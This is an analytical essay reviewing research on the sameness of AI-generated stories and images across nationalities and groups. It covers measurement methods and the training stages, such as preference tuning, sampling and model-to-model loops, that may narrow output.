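Most of the stories have the same plot. The hero lives in or returns to a small town or village that is losing its people, its land or its traditions, and saves it by bringing the neighbours together, often at a festival. In the American version, a woman comes home from a stressful job in the city and decides to stay. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the hero teaches everyone the traditional dances. There is hardly any romance, and the most common word in the collection is "heart". Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles beginning "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones share the title "The Whispering Pines".

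In the Norwegian stories, a village girl with a name like Freya or Astrid walks into the forest and meets a guardian spirit, who warns her that people and nature are out of balance. She then goes home and organises a festival. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Freya is a very rare name in Norway today, and that deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. They are more concerned about the plot. In the best-known Norwegian folktales, Askeladden, the "Ash Lad", leaves an oppressive family, tricks his opponents, and wins the princess and half the kingdom. He never considers going back.

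The Palestinian stories differ most from the pattern, because the conflict is often prominent in them. In one, Amal and her grandmother are picking olives when an Israeli army patrol arrives and soldiers with batons attack a group of young men. The villagers march, plant olive trees and hold a festival, but the soldiers return and the story ends unresolved. In another, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp, where they paint murals, and years later a peace agreement lets them go home. The word "stand" usually describes resistance in these stories ("stand firm", "stand together"), whereas in the Norwegian ones it is mostly literal.

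The Israeli stories are blander. The hero often has an Arab neighbour as a friend, or one Arab parent. The opponents are vague, such as "masked individuals" who try to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to build hotels on an olive grove. Some of the Indian stories also depart from the plot, with heroes who want to leave their village to get an education, though many come back.

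Rettberg and Wigers call the stories overwhelmingly alike, but they didn't read them all or count how many follow the plot. They used one prompt and one small model, GPT-4o mini, which is now well behind the best. They ask whether the prompt caused the similarity, and it may well have contributed. Someone who asks for "a Norwegian story" seems to want something distinctively Norwegian, so a plot about heritage is a reasonable guess, and a human writer given the same instructions might also write about a fjord. They generated 50 more stories without specifying a nationality, which could help to settle this, but they don't analyse them separately. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) mentions an exploratory study by Brigham that found the same names, places, jobs and themes recurring across five systems. Repetition is therefore not peculiar to GPT-4o mini, though other systems may not produce this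 plot as often.

### What is left without the names

The Norwegian stories suggest that the model adapts a story to a country mainly by changing surface details. Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. They distinguish "templated localisation", in which a story keeps a generic plot and changes only details such as names, foods and places, from "holistic localisation", in which the culture also affects the plot, the setting or the values.

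Their example of a templated story is about honesty. Someone buys a snack after sports practice, notices he was given too much change, and returns the extra money. In the American version, Mark buys a sandwich after baseball, and in the Indian version, Biren buys a samosa after cricket. In the holistic version, Biren drives an auto-rickshaw in Mumbai. He is tired and almost home after his last fare when he finds a passenger's bag, and he turns round to return it.

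Templated localisation is sometimes what a user needs. A teacher who changes dollars to rupees in an arithmetic problem wants the arithmetic to stay the same. It is more of a problem when someone asks for an Indian story and gets a generic one with Indian details, such as samosas, added.

Bhatt and colleagues had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics, such as corruption and recognition, for children of 193 nationalities. With five stories for each request, they had about 120,000 from each model. Their test has three steps:

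1. Score every word by how strongly it goes with each nationality. "Cricket" gets a high score for India if it appears in Indian stories much more often than its overall frequency would predict.
2. Train a classifier, a program that sorts texts, to guess the nationality from the full story. Then blank out the highest-scoring words, a little more of the vocabulary each time, until the classifier does no better than chance.
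3. Measure how many sequences of words the blanked stories have in common.

Two sentences from the paper show how blanking can reveal a template. "A cat sat on the table" and "A dog sat on the floor" contain eight different two-word sequences between them and share two, "sat on" and "on the". Suppose "cat" and "table" are typical of one culture, and "dog" and "floor" of another. Blanking those words turns both sentences into "A ___ sat on the ___", so they now share every sequence. The real test used four-word sequences.

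The classifier identified the nationality of GPT-4o mini's stories almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance once Bhatt and colleagues blanked the top 11% of the vocabulary. Across the five models, the share that had to be blanked ranged from 9% to 17%. The remaining text contained many stock phrases. "There lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, followed by a name such as Timmy, Liwei, Julien or Arjun. Stories for 58 nationalities had a child who "loved to play" or "loved playing" something, such as baseball for Americans and hockey for Canadians.

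The percentages are less decisive than they sound because they count distinct words, not the share of the text that those words take up. Bhatt and colleagues also trained the classifier on complete stories, where the names reveal the answer, so it could succeed without learning anything about plots. Its failure on the blanked stories therefore doesn't prove that their plots are the same. Training a new classifier on the blanked stories would be a harder test.

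The shared sequences are better evidence, although the numbers are small. Two GPT-4o mini stories on the same topic for different nationalities shared on average 1.6% of their four-word sequences, and 2.1% after the national words were blanked out. Blanking an equal number of random words lowered the figure to 0.8%, presumably because this broke up phrases that the stories shared. A more useful comparison is with stories for the same country. After blanking, stories for different countries were 83% as similar to one another as stories for a single country, up from 74% before. Apart from the national words, changing the nationality made only a modest difference to the wording. But this measure detects only repeated wording, and two stories could have the same plot without sharing any four-word sequence. Human writers of children's stories also use stock openings.

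Bhatt and colleagues also compared the national words with SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about different countries, rated for offensiveness. For GPT-4o mini, the national words of 61 countries included at least one stereotype. The average rating was neutral or inoffensive for 42 of those countries and offensive for the other 19, most of them in the Global South, especially Africa and West Asia. The matches included "violent" for Syria and "beggar" for Bangladesh.

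This finding suggests which stories an auditor should read first, but it is weak evidence about how the stories portray Syrians. Even in Australia, which had the highest proportion, matches made up less than 2% of the national words, so a country's average could depend on one or two matches. The comparison also ignores context, so a "violent" storm would count as a match.

### Choosing between two stories

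Neither of these studies compared the models with human writers, but *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) did. It used 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write, and two human stories for each prompt. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, also wrote two stories for each prompt.

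Rating the similarity of two stories on a scale from one to ten is hard, so Thennal and Hatzel set an easier task. A judge reads a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and chooses the one closer to the reference. The judge considers the theme, the course of events and the outcome, and ignores names, setting and style. Two people judged each of 100 such sets and agreed 86% of the time. When one model wrote the reference, and a different model and a person wrote the other two stories, the judges chose the other model's story 91% of the time.

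The full comparison had 53,240 sets, too many for people to read, so GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and another program compared the summaries. This method agreed with the human judgements 82% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel used it to calculate each writer's "self-similarity". When the reference and one of the two choices are both by Claude, for example, Claude's self-similarity is how often the method picks that choice. Nearly all the larger models scored between 80% and 90%, with Kimi K2.5 lower at 74%. Humans scored 30.8%.

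Random choices would give 50%, so the human figure means that a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This can happen if people's stories are widely scattered and the models' stories lie near the middle. For example, if one human story is four miles north of the centre and another is four miles east, they are 5.7 miles apart, but each is only four miles from a model's story at the centre. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the largest models write a "mean" story, which is fairly close to any individual human story but lacks the variety of the human stories as a set. Simple attempts to make the models vary their stories had little effect.

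Self-similarity also depends on which other writers are in the comparison, so the human figure is not always 30.8%. It was 6.8% in a separate comparison with only the four most advanced models, where GPT-5 judged the stories directly and Thennal and Hatzel kept its most confident answers. It was 50% in another comparison with three versions of one small model, whose stories were unlike people's.

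Other studies describe typical features of AI stories. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that 79% of AI stories had no subplots, and that the main character brought about the resolution in 69% of them, compared with 46% of human stories. The AI stories also conveyed emotion through bodily sensations about twice as often as the human stories did. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that different models independently reuse the same narrative moves.

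### What Reddit stories can stand for

Thennal and Hatzel chose human stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes. They used only pairs posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have changed a story after reading the other's. The stories are popular short pieces by amateurs writing in English, so they can't represent novels or storytelling in Ghana. Readers on the forum may also have voted for surprising twists, which would make the human stories look more varied than amateur writing generally is.

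The self-similarity comparison is also uneven, because the two human stories for a prompt presumably came from different people, while a model's two stories came from the same model. One person writing twice on the same prompt might be repetitive too. But stories from two different models were still much closer to each other than to a person's, which partly answers this objection.

Whether a crowd is the right comparison depends on what the assessor wants to know. If thirty pupils all ask the same chatbot for a story instead of writing their own, one model's ideas replace those of thirty people. A school that wants to know what it would lose should therefore compare the chatbot's stories with those of the whole class. A novelist choosing between a chatbot and a human co-writer should compare the chatbot's stories with one person's.

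### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models from different companies often write alike, so they don't make up for one another's habits. They sent 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real conversations with chatbots, to more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gave the same motto for a page about success, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

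To measure similarity, Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. If each list is an arrow in space, the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Each model answered each request 50 times. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

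Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, and usually a language and a rough length, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues now describe the unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. To find a better baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues went through the original responses, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

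| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (a language model sorted the answers by idea) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (a program grouped the answers by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, any two answers from one model, as Jiang and colleagues reported | not given | 61% |

The 61% comes from a setting meant to increase variety, and the figure for the ordinary setting is at least as high. Answers to the same request therefore score above 0.8 two to three times as often as they would if they always expressed different ideas. The models do repeat themselves, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

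The two teams also disagree about the answers to one request, for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers on a flat diagram and saw two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original responses available to them, from 43 models, 90% of the answers used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. In new answers from 15 models, most of them more recent, 80% used a river, and the average similarity was still about 0.8. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the answers don't form two groups, but with so many using a river, they are hardly varied.

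Neither team knows how often people would choose a river. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by asking people online to answer three requests, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. Anyone collecting a human baseline now faces the same problem, which is one reason to value writing collected before chatbots became common.

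### New sentences and old plots

Researchers also get conflicting results about how original AI writing is. Thennal and Hatzel describe two studies that measured originality in similar ways, by looking for new word sequences. In one, Lu and colleagues found that professional authors scored 66% higher than models, and that training models to follow human preferences lowered the models' scores. In the other, Padmakumar and colleagues found that further training raised models' scores above the average human's.

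The different human baselines may explain part of the disagreement. A more basic problem is that new wording is weak evidence of variety. A model could write a sentence about Freya and a whispering pine that nobody has written before, in a story it has told many times. Other researchers whom Thennal and Hatzel cite found that counts of new word sequences don't match experts' judgements of creativity.

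Schaeffer and colleagues found that a high similarity score between embeddings was only a modest guide to whether two answers expressed the same idea. They also point out that nobody has checked any measure of variety against human judgements on the scale of these studies. Until somebody does, an auditor would do well to use two measures that work differently, such as shared wording and the three-story judgement.

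Any set of stories looks uniform if the description is general enough. In 1928 the Russian scholar Vladimir Propp broke folktales down into recurring events, such as a departure from home, a kidnapping and a rescue, and wrote their plots as formulas, but few people would conclude that the storytellers lacked imagination. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) criticises popular Chinese models for repeating a plot in which a hero sets out, conquers an enemy and triumphs, but many adventure stories by people have the same plot. A finding of sameness means little unless the researcher also describes human stories of the same genre at the same level of detail and finds more variety in them.

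The plot that Rettberg and Wigers found resembles the human-written plots of the Hallmark Channel's romantic television films. They cite a New York Times analysis of 424 Hallmark films, 40% of which had a heroine who returns to her small hometown. They give no equivalent count for the AI stories, so we cannot say how much more repetitive the model is than Hallmark. But Hallmark viewers have chosen that formula and can easily find something else, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a Norwegian story has not chosen it, and may not recognise it when the story includes local details such as a forest spirit.

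### When sameness disadvantages a group

If a model does use one plot for every country, readers everywhere lose some variety, but that alone doesn't show that any group is worse off than the others.

The plot may suit some countries better than others. If it comes from American films and novels, American readers get something like a genre they already have, while Norwegian readers get an imported story with local details. Rettberg and Wigers suspect this, and it is plausible, but their evidence is limited. They compare the model's Norwegian stories with old folktales, but Norwegians today also write crime novels, and plenty of American fiction is nothing like a Hallmark film. A fairer test would collect recent stories by people in each country, then measure whether the model's American stories are closer to real American ones than its Norwegian stories are to real Norwegian ones. The University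 of Bergen's *AI Stories* project, which includes the study by Rettberg and Wigers, is examining Scandinavian, Australian and Indian narratives alongside North American ones, so it may provide some of this evidence.

Another argument is that the same plot can distort one group's situation more than another's. A festival that saves an American town from a property developer is a harmless fantasy. In a village where soldiers have just beaten young men, the same solution makes the problem seem to be a lack of community spirit rather than a military occupation. A plot that always restores tradition also suits people who are happy with their traditions better than people who want to change them, such as the Iranian schoolgirls who protested against the compulsory hijab. The objection is to a story in which nothing changes, and the sameness matters because it leaves readers no other story to compare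 it with. Whether such stories change how readers see an occupation or a protest is a separate question.

A single figure for a whole system can also hide how narrowly it represents a particular group. A model might write about straight characters in a hundred ways and gay characters in three, and still look reasonably varied on average. An auditor should therefore calculate variety separately for each group and compare the results. Bhatt and colleagues could do this for nationalities, since they measured how similar the stories for the same country are, but they report only the average over all 193 countries. If the stories for some countries were much more alike than those for the United States, their readers would get less of the range that the model can produce, even if every story was inoffensive.

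## Finding what narrows the output

An audit can show that a system gives one group fewer kinds of story than another, but to change this, a developer also has to know where the narrowing happens. A model that only ever learned a few stories about gay men's holidays needs different training text, but new text alone may do little if the model learned many and later training made most of them improbable.

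The best evidence comes from changing one stage, leaving the others as they were, and comparing many outputs:

| Stage | What to change | Result that would point to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Train two models on collections that differ only in who wrote about the group | The model that learned from the group's own writing tells a wider range of stories |
| Preference tuning | Compare copies of one model from before and after each round of tuning | The range falls between two copies |
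| Safety rules | Switch a rule on and off | Certain subjects or groups disappear when the rule is on |
| Prompt expansion | Send the original and the expanded request to a generator that doesn't rewrite requests | The narrow details appear only with the expanded request |
| Retrieval | Give the model different documents for the same question | The range of the answers follows the documents |
| Sampling | Draw from one model at several settings | The range widens while the quality holds up |
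| Reuse of AI output | Give one copy human material and another copy AI material | The range is smaller with the AI material |

Outsiders can usually test only the later stages, because companies seldom publish their training text, safety rules or intermediate versions of their models. Several stages may also contribute to the same pattern, so finding one cause doesn't rule out others.

### What the training text contains

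Wang and colleagues suggested that models describe blind people the way outsiders imagine them because sighted people write much of the text that mentions blindness. Developers also filter the text before training, and Ziems and colleagues point out that a filter's definition of quality can reflect the developers' values. For instance, a filter that prefers newspaper prose might keep a feature about a disabled athlete and discard a forum where disabled people complain about bus timetables.

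*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variety in models' outputs, reports that non-binary and transgender identities are often absent from both the training data and the outputs. We would expect this if the data were the cause, but it is only a correlation. A pattern in a model that has had no training beyond its initial training on text, such as Apertus-8B's narrow set of jobs for women graduates, is a stronger clue, because it must come from the text or from the way the model learned it.

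Even that doesn't show that outsiders' descriptions were responsible, since women also write about women becoming nurses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one small model on memoirs by gay men, say, and another on newspaper articles about them. None of the studies discussed here does this, so the role of outsiders' writing remains a plausible inference.

A model may also learn a varied subject badly even from good text. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) argues that the more plausible continuations a passage has, the harder it is for a model to learn their true probabilities. Training takes more steps and amplifies the noise in the examples. The paper reports signs of this in artificial tests and in models trained on real text. The opening of a story has far more plausible continuations than a sentence about the capital of France, so the problem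 should be worse for stories. But inaccurate probabilities could make a model's output either too varied or too narrow.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes how Midjourney responds to prompts it doesn't recognise with a few recurring pictures. One, which the paper calls "Lady-Birdhead", shows a stereotyped woman with a bird in place of a hat and appears for quite different prompts. Adding a style to the prompt changes the look of the picture but not its subject. A group that training captions rarely mention might get a default picture in the same way, though the experiment used unfamiliar prompts and didn't test this.

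### Adding more randomness

Sampling is the last step before an output reaches the user, but it is worth checking early because it is easy to test. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely continuations. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely one, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely ones more often. Another setting, top-p, discards the least likely continuations. If these settings caused the narrowing, a user could fix it by changing them.

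Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared how positive book reviews are when written by people and by models. They use the term "generative monoculture" for cases where some feature of a model's outputs varies less than it does in the human writing the model learned from. They took ten reader reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads, a website that was probably in the training data, and asked models for ten reviews of each book. On a scale of positivity from 0 to 1, the readers' reviews averaged above 0.95 for 2.8% of the books, while those by Meta's Llama-2-chat did so for 82.1%.

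That figure comes from a fairly high temperature of 1.2, with no continuations discarded. Asking the model to write as one of ten named people lowered it to 58.1%, still far above the readers' figure. At a temperature of 1.5, only about half of the reviews passed a coherence check, which left little room for more randomness.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar result for factual questions. A tuned model answered each of 790 questions ten times, and for 40% of the questions, all ten answers were grouped as having the same meaning. The repetition persisted at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5. Another grouping method put the figure at 79%, so the measured amount of repetition depends heavily on the method. Repetition also matters less here than in stories, because a factual question may have only one good answer. But together the two studies make it unlikely that sampling was the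 main cause of the repetition in the models they tested.

### How a taste for the familiar could sharpen the odds

Preference tuning could narrow a model's outputs even if the raters never meant it to. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) blame raters' "typicality bias", a preference for familiar text. They cite psychological research which found that people tend to like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore pick the one that sounds more like other jokes.

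To see what follows, let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to request x, and let q(x, y) be the answer's real quality. *Verbalized Sampling* assumes that the raters' judgements produce this reward:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

The number α measures how much the raters like familiar text. An answer counts as familiar if the original model, trained on a vast amount of writing, gives it a high probability. The paper's formula also includes a noise term that depends only on the request and drops out later.

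Developers want a tuned model, π, that earns high rewards without moving too far from the original. They maximise the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. Earlier researchers had worked out the solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is always to rescale the probabilities until they add up to 1. Putting the first formula into the second produces the factor exp((α/β) log π₀), which is the same as π₀ to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the π₀ that is already there gives:

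π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(q(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any taste for the familiar, α is above zero and the power γ is above one. Raising probabilities to a power above one favours whatever was already likely. Suppose that a model knows three equally good stories about a gay man's holiday, and that γ is 2, which means that α equals β:

| Invented story | Probability before tuning | Squared | Probability after tuning |
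|---|---|---|---|
| A quarrel with an aunt | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| A skiing trip | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| A broken boiler | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The squares add up to 0.46, so dividing each by 0.46 gives the last column. The quality term is the same for all three stories, so it cancels out. The quarrel story was six times as likely as the boiler story before tuning and is 36 times as likely afterwards. To restore the old ratio, the boiler story's quality term would have to be six times as large as the quarrel story's.

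If each story had started with a probability of one third, squaring would have left them equally likely. On this account, tuning exaggerates a preference the model had already learned, so the training text and the raters produce the narrowing together. A temperature of 0.5 would also square the probabilities, but raising the temperature may not undo the tuning, because temperature acts on each word fragment rather than on whole stories. As the temperature rose, Llama-2-chat's book reviews became incoherent before they became as varied as those written by people.

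Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of answers that raters had scored for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs, each pairing two answers to the same request with the same correctness score, and found that raters tended to score the more familiar answer as more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 when they used one base model to measure familiarity, and 0.65 ± 0.07 when they used another.

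This is good evidence that familiar answers get higher scores, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer is probably easier for a model to predict. The estimates also don't give a value for γ, because they use the average probability per word fragment, whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole answer. The raters were judging helpful answers, and they may judge stories differently.

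### When the raters are represented perfectly

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same solution but reaches a different result. It shows that the tuned model may not match the raters' preferences even when the reward captures them exactly. When a model chooses between two answers, the share of the time it gives each answer after tuning is proportional to that answer's share before tuning multiplied by the share that the reward gives it.

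Suppose that 70% of raters prefer coffee to tea, and that the original model suggests coffee 80% of the time. Multiplying the two shares for each drink gives 0.56 for coffee and 0.06 for tea, so the tuned model suggests coffee about 90% of the time, which is higher than both starting figures. If the original model almost never suggests tea, the tuned model will almost never suggest it either, even if many raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse".

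The two accounts predict different results when raters like two answers equally. Under Xiao and colleagues' formula, the coffee drinker's 80:20 split would not change. With a typicality bias and a power of 2, it would become about 94:6. Both accounts could still be right, because raters who favour familiar text would not score the two answers equally.

Xiao and colleagues want the model's answers to match the raters' preferences, while *Verbalized Sampling* aims to recover the original model's variety. Matching the raters would be a poor goal for stories about a small group if hardly any of its members were raters.

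Xiao and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the standard penalty with one of their own. The mismatch between the model's preferences and those encoded in the reward fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for one model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another. Because they changed the penalty and kept the general procedure, the drop is causal evidence that the standard penalty contributes to the mismatch. They didn't measure how much the penalty narrows stories.

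### Models before and after tuning

Wu and colleagues' book reviews give a rough comparison of Llama-2 before and after tuning. The original Llama-2 gave almost wholly positive reviews to 5.9% of the books, close to the readers' 2.8%. The figure was 44.7% for Vicuna, a version tuned on example answers, and 82.1% for Llama-2-chat, which also had preference tuning. So most of the change came after the original training. But different organisations made the two tuned versions with different data, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much preference tuning added.

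Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide better evidence in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from each round of training. All the models started from the same original. The "Think" line learned to write out its reasoning by imitating answers from two other AI models. The "Instruct" line started from the first Think model and then learned from a broader collection that included answers from three OpenAI models. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each request on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

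| Round of training | Change in variety, Think | Change in variety, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Rewards for answers that a program can check | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

The changes are in percentage points of the original model's variety. Preference tuning reduced variety much more in the Instruct line than in the Think line, probably because the Think line had little left to lose. Other models, which skipped the first two rounds and went straight to training with rewards, kept 93% of the original variety on average.

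In this family, raters' preference for familiar text can explain only part of the loss. The greatest loss came when the model imitated answers written by other models, which is a way of reusing AI output. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the Think answers were so alike because they came from only two teachers. That is reasonable, but the two lines differ in other ways, such as whether the example answers included written reasoning. A cleaner test would vary only the number of teachers.

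The original model's 16 stories for a prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, while the final Think and Instruct models' stories were as varied as about 2.6. Counting new phrases would have made the Think model look more original, because its score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. An AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The tuned models' stories may well be better, but if the judge also favors familiar text, its preference would partly reflect that.

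Some evidence suggests that preference tuning does not always reduce variety. In the Think line, it slightly increased variety on three mathematics and coding tasks, and the final round of training increased variety on most tasks. Variety among wrong answers is also not useful, and Karouzos and colleagues cite Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models retain more variety if one counts only high-quality outputs.

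To allow for this, Karouzos and colleagues looked separately at correct answers on tasks that a program could check. On one instruction-following test, 83% of the loss in variety remained among the correct answers, but on a coding test only 38% did. Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't show how much of the lost variety in fiction was worth keeping.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. When they stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, variety did not return, though it increased slightly for stories. But this is only one possible change. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking a tuned model for several answers with their probabilities restores much of the original variety. If so, tuning makes many stories unlikely without removing them from the model.

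### Rules, rewritten requests and searches

Safety rules could narrow a system's output by making it avoid whole subjects. Dhingra argues that making a model safer can accidentally worsen how it portrays groups, but bases this on a review rather than an experiment. Wu and colleagues found that reviews about topics with words like "rob" and "kill" were much rarer in the model's output than in people's, and thought tuning was the likely cause. They didn't test whether this came from a rule against violent content or a general tendency toward cheerful reviews.

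A developer could settle this by running the same requests with the rule on and off. An outsider could ask for stories about a protest in Iran, in Italy and in an invented country, and compare both the stories and the refusals. Auditors often discard refusals, as Muthukumarana and colleagues did when auditing the bedtime stories, but if a system refuses more often when a request names a particular group, the remaining stories will not show it.

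The evidence about prompt expansion is better because Urman and colleagues changed only the request, which let them trace some stereotyped details to the rewriting. Nobody ran that test on the prompts about Iranian schoolgirls.

Comparing finished systems is less informative. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 kept using wedding rings and hearts to illustrate "marriage", and open arms or released birds to illustrate "freedom". Other models pictured the same ideas differently, so these images aren't the only way to illustrate them. But there were only three pictures of each idea, and the comparison doesn't show whether the repetition comes from the training pictures, the tuning or a rewritten prompt.

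Many chatbots also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find, which is called retrieval. If the easiest pages to find about a Ghanaian festival are English-language travel guides, the answer may describe the festival as tourists see it. To test this, a researcher could give the model pages by local writers instead and see whether the answer changes. Retrieval could also widen what people see. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Wright and colleagues in which language models gave less varied output than a basic web search, so a model that used a range of search results might give more varied answers than one relying on what it learned in training.

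### Machines that redraw each other's pictures

AI systems increasingly pass their outputs to one another, and small losses could accumulate with each exchange. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, tested this by connecting an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran each of 100 deliberately varied starting prompts at seven temperatures, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

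Nearly all the original subjects disappeared. One run began with a prime minister studying papers about a fragile peace deal, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious room decorated in red. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". Higher temperatures made each round more variable but did not prevent the drift.

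They sorted the final descriptions from all 700 runs into 12 groups. The number 12 shouldn't be taken too literally, because the sorting method divides any collection into groups, and each group contains many different pictures. It matters more that the runs at a single temperature had needed about 15 to 20 groups. If each temperature had led to its own set of subjects, all the runs together should have needed more groups than the runs at one temperature did.

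The experiment shows that a picture's subject can be lost through repeated use, without any new training. It is less clear why the pictures end up where they do. Hintze and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause, but they did not vary it to check. Hintze says in Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that the common denominator in the data is "what we take pictures of". The instructions may also have contributed, since LLaVA had to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which seems likely to favour dramatic subjects such as stormy skies over ordinary ones such as filing cabinets.

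In a further test, Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, while the choice of generator accounted for only 0.2%. This suggests that, at least in these pairs, the descriptions deserve more attention than the drawing. But the two choices left most of the variation unexplained, and the figures measure how much the descriptions changed, not why they moved toward lighthouses rather than cathedrals.

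People's descriptions lose details too. Hintze and colleagues cite experiments dating back to the 1930s in which people passed on a story or picture from memory, one after another, until it matched what they already expected. The Hintze experiment included no such chain of people, so it can't show whether machines narrow the range of pictures faster than people would.

### Who disappears in the loop

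*Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with this process, in which toilets and fire hydrants tended to disappear from the pictures after about ten rounds, while people, elephants, trains and apples did not.

The same thing can happen to groups of people. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, started from photographs of faces showing different emotions. One model described the emotion in each photograph, and another drew a new picture from the description. After a single round, the happy faces had changed as follows:

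| Happy faces | Original photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 16.37% | 0.65% |
| Black | 8.18% | 19.73% |
| Female | 59.14% | 91.96% |
| Aged 40 or over | 24.98% | 7.86% |

This may have happened because the descriptions left out details about the people. The instructions covered only the emotion, and the descriptions rarely mentioned anyone's ethnicity or age and usually called the subject a "person". The generator filled in the rest and hardly ever produced an Asian face. Adding the missing details to the descriptions would be a simple way to test this explanation, and would show how much of the change comes from leaving details out and how much from the generator's defaults.

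In another set of photographs, the share of women in sports pictures rose, contrary to the usual stereotype that links sport with men. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model labelled the generated faces, choosing from only three ethnic categories. The fall in Asian faces is so large that labelling errors seem unlikely to explain all of it, but human reviewers should check a sample of the labels.

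### Back into the training text

AI output can also affect later models by becoming part of their training data. Rare stories are the most likely to disappear. If a model tells the broken-boiler story 2% of the time, a sample of 100 of its stories has a 13% chance of not including it. A new model that learned about holidays only from that sample would then have no example of it. Before tuning, when the story had a probability of 10%, the chance of losing it this way was about 1 in 38,000.

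*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) summarises experiments in which models repeatedly trained on AI output produced less varied language, more biased text or more uniform images. These experiments are evidence that such training can cause these changes, but they don't show how far the changes have already happened in commercial models, whose developers can mix in human writing and filter out poor material.

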